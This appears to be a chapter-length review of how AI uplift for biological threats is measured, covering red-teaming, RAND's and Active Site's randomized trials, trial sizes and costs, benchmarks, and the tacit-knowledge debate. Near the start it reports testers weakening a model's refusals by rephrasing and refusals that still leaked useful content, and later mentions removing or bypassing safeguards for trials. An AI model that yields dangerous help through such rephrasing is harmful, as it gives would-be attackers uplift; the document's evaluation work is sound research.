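Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in total testing GPT-5.5 by talking to it. They found that they could sometimes weaken its refusals by changing how they asked, and that some refusals still contained useful information. A program that only counted refusals would have recorded those answers as safe.

The scientists also gave the model a research aim and a set of samples from an unpublished study. The model proposed experiments that largely matched those in the study. This is good evidence of scientific ability because the model could not have copied the answer from a paper.

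A single dangerous answer proves that a model can produce one, but it does not show how often ordinary users would get the same help. If an experienced wheelbuilder gets perfect instructions on the fortieth attempt, the company knows that the model can give them, but not whether two or fifty of sixty beginners would succeed. Finding nothing dangerous is even weaker evidence, because another expert might have asked a better question.

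The results also depend heavily on who the experts are. Anthropic had experts rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1 from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated its uplift 0.

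An average would hide that disagreement. The third chemist may have asked worse questions, worked on a problem the model handled badly, or known too much to learn anything from it. With so few experts, it is hard to tell which. The ratings are also only opinions about uplift. Measuring it would require comparing the experts' results with and without the model.

Anthropic ran a more structured exercise on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists, two plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with someone skilled at using AI models. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

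The exercise suggests that the model helped generalists catch up with specialists. But only five teams took part, and all of them used the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. That feedback is useful, but it cannot replace a comparison group.

### RAND's exercise with a comparison group

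RAND's 2024 study of biological attack planning was partway between red-teaming and a human uplift trial. Fifteen small teams played attackers and wrote plans, and RAND randomly decided which teams could use an AI model. It did not publicly name the models, which dated from 2023.

The plans from cells with AI were not significantly better or worse than those from cells without it (p = 0.64). If AI had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND observed would still occur by chance about 64% of the time.

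Random assignment let RAND fairly estimate what the AI added, which ordinary red-teaming cannot do. But 15 cells are too few for a precise estimate. Even with the cells split almost equally, the study would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI lifted the average cell above roughly 93% of the cells without it. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a huge benefit from the models of 2023, at least for planning on paper, but RAND could easily have missed a smaller benefit that still mattered.

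## How is a human uplift trial run, and what does it cost?

The largest published laboratory trial of AI uplift cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, yet it was too small to reliably detect a doubling in participants' success rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153-person trial in unusual detail. The nonprofit Active Site ran it with METR over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants used harmless materials to attempt five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

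### Choosing the novices

Hong and colleagues defined a novice as someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. They recruited participants around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. The definition did not limit knowledge, so biology students with little laboratory experience could take part.

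That is closer to OpenAI's idea of a novice than to a member of the public with no scientific training. Participants also had to be available four hours a day, five days a week, which may have selected for motivated people.

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins such as students. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies, including some in education and software engineering. (Hong co-wrote both papers.) The practitioners said that stand-ins have different motives and constraints from real attackers. Even ordinary professionals can be too expensive to recruit. One researcher studying legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

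### Choosing what the control group may use

The control group in Active Site's trial could use search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and YouTube. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging apps. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on both the laptops and the network.

These rules describe an isolated person with today's internet but no AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. Paskov and colleagues recommend separately stating what the control group actually used and what reference point the uplift is judged against. If a company's policy measures uplift against the AI models of 2023, a trial whose control group had no AI would not directly provide the comparison it needs.

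Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, in which the model attempts the task alone. If its plan is as good as one a person writes with its help, the person was mostly passing on the model's output. This condition is cheap for written tasks, but in a laboratory the model would need a robot or a human assistant to do the physical work.

### Assigning people at random and keeping the groups apart

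Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group will start out much more skilled or persistent than the other. An independent statistician assigned Active Site's participants using a public source of random numbers, so that anyone could later check the draw for tampering. The statistician did this separately for the morning and afternoon sessions to ensure enough laboratory space.

The groups then have to stay different, but practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that members of the control group may secretly use AI or pick up AI advice from friends in the other group. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug.

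Leaks make uplift look smaller than it is. In the bicycle wheel example, the uplift was 40 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group secretly used the model and did as well as the people who were supposed to have it, the measured uplift would be:

40 × (1 − 0.25) = 30 points

Active Site had the two groups work in separate rooms and supplied their laptops and phones. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it. Practitioners suggested an "amnesty" after a study, in which participants can confess without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data.

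Paying people for success makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

### Training people and removing refusals

A beginner who has never used a chatbot may get little from a very capable one, so everyone in Active Site's trial received four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned them to groups. Because both groups received the training, it could not explain a difference between them.

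It is hard to know whether four hours was enough. According to METR (2026), 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose a failed experiment. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that safety researchers often confuse how well people use a model now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A short trial mostly measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the second.

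A model's refusals can also hide uplift, as they probably did in RAND's hacking trial. In provisional advice on uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that measuring a model's full potential may require giving participants a version without safeguards or helping them bypass the safeguards. Active Site's participants used models with the safety classifiers switched off, although the models could still refuse requests as they were trained to.

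### When the model changes halfway through

AI companies often update their models without telling users. One practitioner in the interview study was preparing a cybersecurity experiment when a model began refusing requests it had previously answered, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues consider this problem distinctive to AI research, since a drug's formula does not change during a trial.

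Participants in the AI group of Active Site's trial could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including new ones released during the trial. GPT-5 became available on August 7, 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison between the groups was still fair. But the trial measured the effect of a changing collection of models, which makes it less useful for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

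A company testing its own model can easily keep one version fixed. Outside researchers need the developer to guarantee this for the whole trial.

### Choosing the endpoint and hiding the groups from graders

The endpoint is the result that decides whether a participant has succeeded. Active Site's main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. That is closer to what an attacker would need than completing a single step, but few people in either group managed it.

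An easier endpoint makes smaller trials possible. If 30% of the control group can complete a step, a trial needs about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. However, a model that helps people through an early step might not help them finish. Active Site also recorded progress through individual steps, which is a good compromise as long as nobody treats completing an intermediate step as completing the whole task.

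Even a simple endpoint can be misleading. Active Site counted participants as choosing the right materials if they requested them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

Graders should not know which participants had AI, because they might judge borderline work more generously if they expect AI to help. In Active Site's trial, two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them before assessment, and no other staff knew which group a sample came from. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their confidence or effort, but a real attacker would know this too.

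Blinding also made it safer to correct the scoring rules. Active Site lowered the passing mark for one task fivefold after the trial, because the supplies it had provided made the original mark unrealistic. The researchers did this before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen a mark to favor one group.

### Deciding in advance what would matter

Researchers can find a pattern in almost any data if they try enough analyses. Preregistration, publicly recording the plan beforehand, makes this harder. Active Site registered its main hypothesis before the trial began and its full analysis plan before unblinding. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to host a confidential register for studies whose plans are too sensitive to publish.

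A plan should also specify how much uplift would count as material, as Amazon's did. A statistical test can show that an effect is probably real, but not that it is large enough to justify stronger safeguards. Hong and colleagues note that experts disagree on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift as a ratio, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. In a small trial, that warning could be false because the control group may, by chance, include nobody who can succeed without AI. If 6.6% of people can, a control group of 30 has about a 13% chance (0.934³⁰) of having no successes.

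Trial results can also be compared with predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of Active Site's trial. On average, they expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Having these predictions on record makes it harder to claim afterwards that everyone expected the actual result.

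### How many people does a trial need?

The required number depends on how common success is, how large an effect the researchers want to detect and how sure they want to be of detecting it. An approximate formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which tests only for improvement and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when AI makes no difference. Similarly, z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and is 0.842 for 80% power.

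In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of the control group succeeded. To detect a doubling to 13.2%:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] ÷ 0.066²

n = 6.185 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356 ≈ 250

A trial would therefore need about 250 people in each group, or 500 in total. Active Site used a more conservative test designed for small numbers of successes, which would raise the requirement to roughly 280 per group.

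The same formula gives very different answers for other effects:

| Success rate with AI, up from 6.6% | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% (1.5 times) | 860 | 1,500 |
| 13.2% (2 times) | 250 | 440 |
| 19.8% (3 times) | 78 | 137 |
| 33% (5 times) | 25 | 44 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power to reduce the chance of overlooking a dangerous model. They also recommend designing trials to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. A trial of Active Site's size is big enough to detect a fivefold increase but far too small to detect a doubling.

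Active Site had planned for a higher baseline, expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have required about 75 people per group for 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder for beginners than the pilot work had suggested.

A comparison by Gupta and colleagues shows that most weapons-related uplift studies are smaller still. OpenAI's 2024 study had 100 participants, but they were split between experts and students. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, the median size was 110 people. The largest had nearly 5,000, so much bigger trials are possible, though perhaps not in a laboratory.

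### What a null result can rule out

Active Site found no significant difference on its main endpoint. Of the 77 people with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the 76 without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift is −10 to +7 percentage points.

This result rules out the increase of about 22 points that the researchers had planned for, at least for these people, models and tasks. It does not rule out a doubling, which would be an increase of only 6.6 points. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12.4%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17.5%. (They expressed these as odds ratios of 2 and 3.)

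A company that had set its limit beforehand at an uplift of 10 points could treat this result as good evidence that the models were below it, but a company that had set its limit at a doubling could not. A company that had set no limit could choose whichever interpretation it preferred.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the uplift is smaller than a preset limit, instead of reporting "no significant difference". This also requires a large trial. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of both groups succeeded, a trial would need about 305 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the uplift was below 5 percentage points.

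A larger sample cannot make up for a poor choice of task. An attacker may have several ways to reach the same goal, and a trial usually covers one. As a practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on the others. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks, explaining at least a quarter of the variation in them. That would be useful evidence, but evaluators would still have to assume that the results carry over to dangerous tasks.

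### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for planning, running and reporting these trials. They draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Five principles underlie them:

- The endpoint should measure the ability that researchers care about.
- The design should show that AI caused any difference.
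- Researchers should state which people, tasks and settings the result applies to.
- The statistics should be strong enough to support the conclusion.
- Other people should be able to check and repeat the work.

Many of the guidelines address problems that practitioners raised in the interview study. For instance, researchers should fix the model version, monitor the control group for AI use and record participants' experience with AI. The guidelines also include a standard sentence for reporting results. For Active Site's trial, it might read: "Among novices attempting three laboratory tasks, access to leading mid-2025 AI models changed the completion rate by −1 percentage point (95% interval −10 to +7), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks." This wording makes it hard to mistake the result for a general finding that AI does not help.

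The most debatable guideline is that researchers should require p < 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, before claiming a new effect. The reason is that early false positives could mislead a young field. With a two-sided test and 80% power, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would then take about 540 people per group instead of 250.

That makes sense for establishing scientific facts, but it conflicts with the advice from Vaccaro and colleagues to worry more about missed dangers. A company can follow both if it doesn't wait for scientific proof. The guidelines recommend describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of just significant or not, and a company could decide beforehand to add safeguards when the evidence is only suggestive.

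The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials. It calls for expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses the guidelines to make policy.

Demanding standards could discourage small teams from running trials at all. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts on human research in AI safety and ethics, uses the term "human-washing" for the opposite danger, which is including people in a study without enough rigour, so that the study looks better grounded than it is. A company that tests eight volunteers and announces that it found no uplift could fairly face this criticism.

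### Time, staff and money

Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 23,000 hours in total. The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper appeared on February 18, 2026, almost eight months after the first session. That period excludes most of the preparation, such as designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting.

METR estimates that companies have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the pace has not slowed since then. Anthropic made threshold decisions about new models in June, July, September and November 2026. If a trial of its June model, Claude Mythos 5, had started on release day and taken as long as Active Site's, the results would appear in about February 2027. A company that ran its own trial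 could see the results before they were published, but probably not before it released the model.

The $1.9 million cost works out to about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a 500-person trial would cost $6.2 million, but it should cost less because, according to METR, most of the costs are fixed. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run complicated operations, a bigger obstacle than money.

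METR also argues that a trial costs about as much as developing a major biology benchmark, and estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. This comparison makes trials look somewhat cheaper relative to benchmarks than they are, because testing another model costs little once a benchmark exists. If 13 models take a $0.4 million test, its development costs about $31,000 per model. METR replies that models saturate most benchmarks within months. That is true of benchmarks used as alarms, but trial results also go out of date quickly.

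Trials with experts would be harder still, because far fewer experts are available to recruit and it is less clear what counts as success when a team is trying to invent something new. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

### Ethics review and dangerous results

An institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, approved Active Site's plan and every later change. Participants gave written consent and could leave without losing pay for time already spent. They also completed laboratory safety training. A separate biosafety committee was involved as well.

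A trial about weapons could also endanger people outside it, by teaching participants dangerous skills or producing something hazardous. Active Site used non-hazardous substitutes and kept the tasks separate, so that completing all of them would not produce a dangerous virus. These precautions made the trial less realistic, since participants never had to combine the tasks, obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

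Publishing the results is also a risk, because a detailed account of where AI helps most could be useful to an attacker. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed this risk and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had one representative on the board, and the Forum represents companies whose models were in the trial. Neither funder had authority over the design, and the preregistered plan would have made it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Even so, a board with no industry members would be better placed to decide whether to publish evidence against the industry's products.

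Secrecy is another drawback. Practitioners expected to leave three of the 16 studies in the interview research unpublished because of security or commercial concerns. Paskov and colleagues suggest showing the sensitive parts to governments and qualified reviewers, and giving the public enough detail to interpret the result.

A trial may also find high uplift from a model that millions of people already use. METR therefore recommends that companies build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and decide which results would lead them to turn the safeguards on. A company can then respond in days rather than spend months developing filters, but this approach does not work for a model that anyone can download.

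### Ways to get answers sooner

METR proposes running a large trial every six months and relying on benchmarks in between. The trials would show whether high benchmark scores still overstate what people can do. METR accepts that this works only if companies can tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

If six months is too long, METR suggests running a continuous trial in which new participants get the latest models. A standing pool of people who have already passed screening and safety training would save more time. The pool would need regular replacements because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices. Researchers would also have to keep adding people to the control group, so that they don't compare participants using the latest AI with people who had only the previous year's internet.

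Adaptive designs change a trial according to rules set in advance. Halfway through, for example, researchers could check the overall success rate without looking at each group's results, and recruit more people if success was rarer than expected. That check would have revealed Active Site's main problem, but Active Site had assigned all 153 people to groups at once. To adapt, it would have had to run smaller cohorts one after another, and three eight-week cohorts would have taken about six months.

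Researchers can also stop a trial early if the result is already clear, but they have to use a stricter test, because checking the results twice at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%.

Old trials can provide evidence about new models. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, used conversations from Active Site's trial to compare the advice of mid-2025 and 2026 models, and found that newer models avoided several consequential mistakes. This method needs no new participants and uses questions from real novices. But a person who received a better answer would probably have asked a different next question, so the rest of the old conversation is less relevant. The method therefore works best for single decisions with a clear right answer. It also cannot show whether the person would have done the laboratory work correctly.

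MATS's *Active Site*, a project listing for a research fellowship, describes Active Site's plans to combine data from a new 2026 novice study with earlier results. One project would estimate how participants would have done with a different model. Another would build a simulated laboratory, in which an AI agent or a person chooses a step and receives an outcome based on what happened to real participants. Developers could run the simulation on each new model. The researchers plan to check their estimates against real outcomes kept out of the analysis. This check is essential because a simulation based on old data could be badly wrong about a model that people use in new ways.

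Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a simpler formula that would predict uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = (β₁ × score on benchmark 1) + (β₂ × score on benchmark 2) + …

Researchers would estimate each weight β from past trials. A company would then run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift was worryingly high. But a trial like Active Site's, which gave people a mixture of models, provides at most one data point. Estimating even two or three weights reliably would take many more trials than anyone has published, all with similar tasks and participants.

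## Do benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model?

In 2025, AI models that outscored experts on biology benchmarks made novices much better at answering biology questions but did not clearly help them finish laboratory work. The best evidence comes from two studies that used many of the same models. A later analysis traced part of the gap to the models' mistakes on a step that required no hands-on skill, so newer models may well help more. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested that yet.

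### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI wanted to test people because it thought fixed questions would miss some of what a person can get from a model. Its paper *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) explains that a person can tailor a question, correct the model's mistakes and follow up, which an automated benchmark does not do.

For this study, the company recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants completed five written research tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

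GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and there was no evidence that GPT-4 made anyone faster.

Experts gained more than students, but OpenAI also gave the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, which the students did not have. The study therefore cannot show how much of the experts' larger gain came from their knowledge and how much from fewer refusals.

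OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and said it did not know how large an increase would be meaningful. The numbers matter little now because GPT-4 is far behind current models. The idea that people can get more out of a model than a benchmark does is still important, and a later study tested it.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study led by Scale AI and SecureBio, gave benchmark questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long problem-solving or coding task, with or without AI.

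The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure appears to be an odds ratio, like the one from Britain's protocol-writing trial. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase.

The gain varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
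| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The long-form virology task was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which AI did not help. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for it, so they did not have to search for it. According to Scale AI, this probably reduced the benefit of having a model. It suggests that much of the AI's advantage on other tasks came from finding the right information. (The researchers also left out part of the instructions by accident, and some models refused to answer, so this result is less reliable than the others.)

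Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On VCT, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison favors the novices, though, because the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

People using a model here often did worse than the model alone, though OpenAI had expected them to improve on its results. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better, since novices who overrule a more knowledgeable model will usually lose marks.

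The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This difference may not show much about how well novices work with AI, because a few participants found some of the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

Another weakness is that the study's results on the six question-and-answer tests came from only ten people. Some participants already had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, so a typical beginner might gain less.

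### Novices working in a laboratory

Active Site's 153-person laboratory trial tested whether similar help would carry over to physical work. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve over the 39 sessions but left them to find their own instructions and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, only four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five with only the internet (6.6%).

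The results for individual tasks, which come partly from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, were a little better for AI:

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production, using a harmless substitute (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 7% | 10% |

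The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the main measure, which was finishing all three core tasks. These results are compatible because so few people finished all three that one or two participants could reverse the order of the groups.

The largest difference was in cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive and growing. The gain was 13.5 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. This result is still only suggestive, because it was one of several comparisons and leaves out people who dropped out. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

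After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Their statistical model gave a 95% probability that the true ratio was between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. It also gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

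A more detailed analysis found that the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the steps within each task came one after another, so people who got ahead early could account for a lead at many later steps. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress, even if few of them finished.

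Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Heavier AI users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

### Why did the two studies differ?

Both studies offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models are not a good explanation for the difference in results. Safeguards do not explain it either. Active Site's study found the smaller effect, even though its participants used models with the safety classifiers switched off, which should have made refusals less of a problem. In the computer-based study, almost 90% of people with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

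Part of the gap comes from the units. The computer-based result of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. Using the internet-only group's 5% accuracy to convert the odds ratio to a ratio of success rates gives about 3.6, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. That interval slightly overlaps with Active Site's. The difference between the two results is probably real, but it is smaller and less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

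*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a paper on threats and governance, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work. The estimates measure success at different things, so converting them to the same units would not make them equivalent. Comparing them is still useful for finding where a model's help on written tests fails to carry over to laboratory work.

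The most important difference may be that novices in the computer-based study were given a problem that an expert had already identified and described in technical language, which they could pass on to a model. In the laboratory, a beginner looking at a failed experiment has to work out what is relevant and how to describe it. The beginner then has to carry out the model's advice by hand, which the benchmarks did not test.

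The internet group also had more opportunity to catch up in the laboratory. They could see when an experiment had gone wrong, and they had eight weeks to look for a better method. In the computer-based study, the scores of people without AI barely improved with more time on a task, perhaps because they got no feedback when their approach was wrong.

The trial may also have underestimated what AI will let people do once they have had more practice with it. METR adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But it thinks the result should still lower estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models, because the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions.

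### The models' own mistakes

In their November 2026 reanalysis of the trial, Rodriguez and colleagues showed that the models often gave wrong advice, contrary to the assumption behind all of these explanations.

They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which AI users did slightly worse than the internet group. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so AI should have helped most with this kind of problem.

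The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having requested the right ones, yet only 12 went on to complete the task. Poor laboratory skills seemed the obvious explanation.

But as their notebooks showed, many of the 56 had then used the wrong ones. Based on each person's last attempt, the 77 people with AI divide as follows:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
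| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for that stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 ÷ 29), instead of the 21% implied by the original count (12 ÷ 56).

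The higher figure is probably too optimistic for novices in general, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice may also have been better at laboratory work. There is no way to know how the others would have done with a correct plan.

It is also hard to tell how much of the wrong advice was due to the models and how much to their users. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models did much worse when participants wrote poor prompts, so better prompts might have prevented some of it. But a model that can answer a beginner's badly written question is more dangerous than one that needs an expert to write the question well, and a benchmark with carefully written questions would not distinguish between them.

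The reanalysis supports Romero-Severson and colleagues' case for observing how people work with AI. Active Site's success rates alone could not show whether people failed because of poor hand skills or because they followed a bad plan.

### Would 2026 models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better, which suggests that a new trial could find more uplift. They also conclude, in a passage quoted by Turner (2026) in *November 2026 links*, that the mid-2025 models were less helpful than a current text-based model could have been.

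That is good evidence of improvement on the mistakes they examined. Other tests suggest that current models still have trouble with complete experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) has 65 tasks on designing DNA assembly work, based on real experimental records. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 033*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, that models got individual steps right but failed to combine them into valid procedures. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 30.6% of the tasks in one part of the benchmark.

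A low score on a difficult benchmark is consistent with the reanalysis, because a model can stop making last year's mistakes and still fail at harder design problems. Active Site deliberately simplified its DNA assembly task, so 2026 models may be able to help novices with the trial's version but not with a more realistic one.

### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

The reanalysis added to an older dispute about tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down or teach, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If this knowledge is essential and only comes with experience, even a model that answers every question correctly might not help a novice much.

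The case that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier rests partly on how few people succeeded. Active Site gave participants an equipped laboratory, supplies, unlimited attempts and about 150 hours, and 94% of them still did not complete the core tasks, although they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Of the 29 AI users with a workable plan for DNA assembly, 17 still failed. YouTube was popular with both groups, which also suggests that watching someone work teaches things that written advice does not.

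Some of the tacit knowledge in a weapons programme also belongs to teams whose members have learned to work together, and a person with a chatbot would not have it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that AI mainly gives people acting alone information and help with troubleshooting, but that they remain limited by their expertise and their ability to do the physical work. Organised groups can overcome some of these limits by pooling their skills. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, is often cited for the view that the need for this kind of expertise has held back weapons development.

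Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that this argument treats very different skills as if they were one obstacle. With their colleagues at SecureBio, they estimate how long a person would need to learn each kind:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure from start to finish | Weeks to months |
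| Recognising common problems | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the more basic skills. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including some at high school, engineer living things for an annual competition.

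Those numbers show that basic laboratory skills are common, but they are weak evidence about people working alone, because students usually have teachers and classmates to correct them. The estimated learning times also come from the experience of SecureBio's scientists, not a controlled study.

Active Site's cell culture result is stronger evidence. Within eight weeks, 55% of novices with no mentor and no AI succeeded at the task. People had expected it to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the result challenges the usual assumption about tacit knowledge.

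In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) take a stronger position than Jia and her colleagues. They argue from examples of model responses that AI could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Active Site's trial a few months later makes this look too confident, at least for beginners, because guidance that looked good did not reliably lead to success even on simplified tasks. However, the trial does not show what a more skilled or persistent person could have done with the same guidance.

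Both sides accept that expert judgement takes years to develop, but they disagree about whether someone needs it to do serious harm. These trials cannot settle that disagreement because their tasks are harmless. It also matters whether AI can supply the judgement that a person lacks.

Current models do not seem able to choose the next experiment reliably. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

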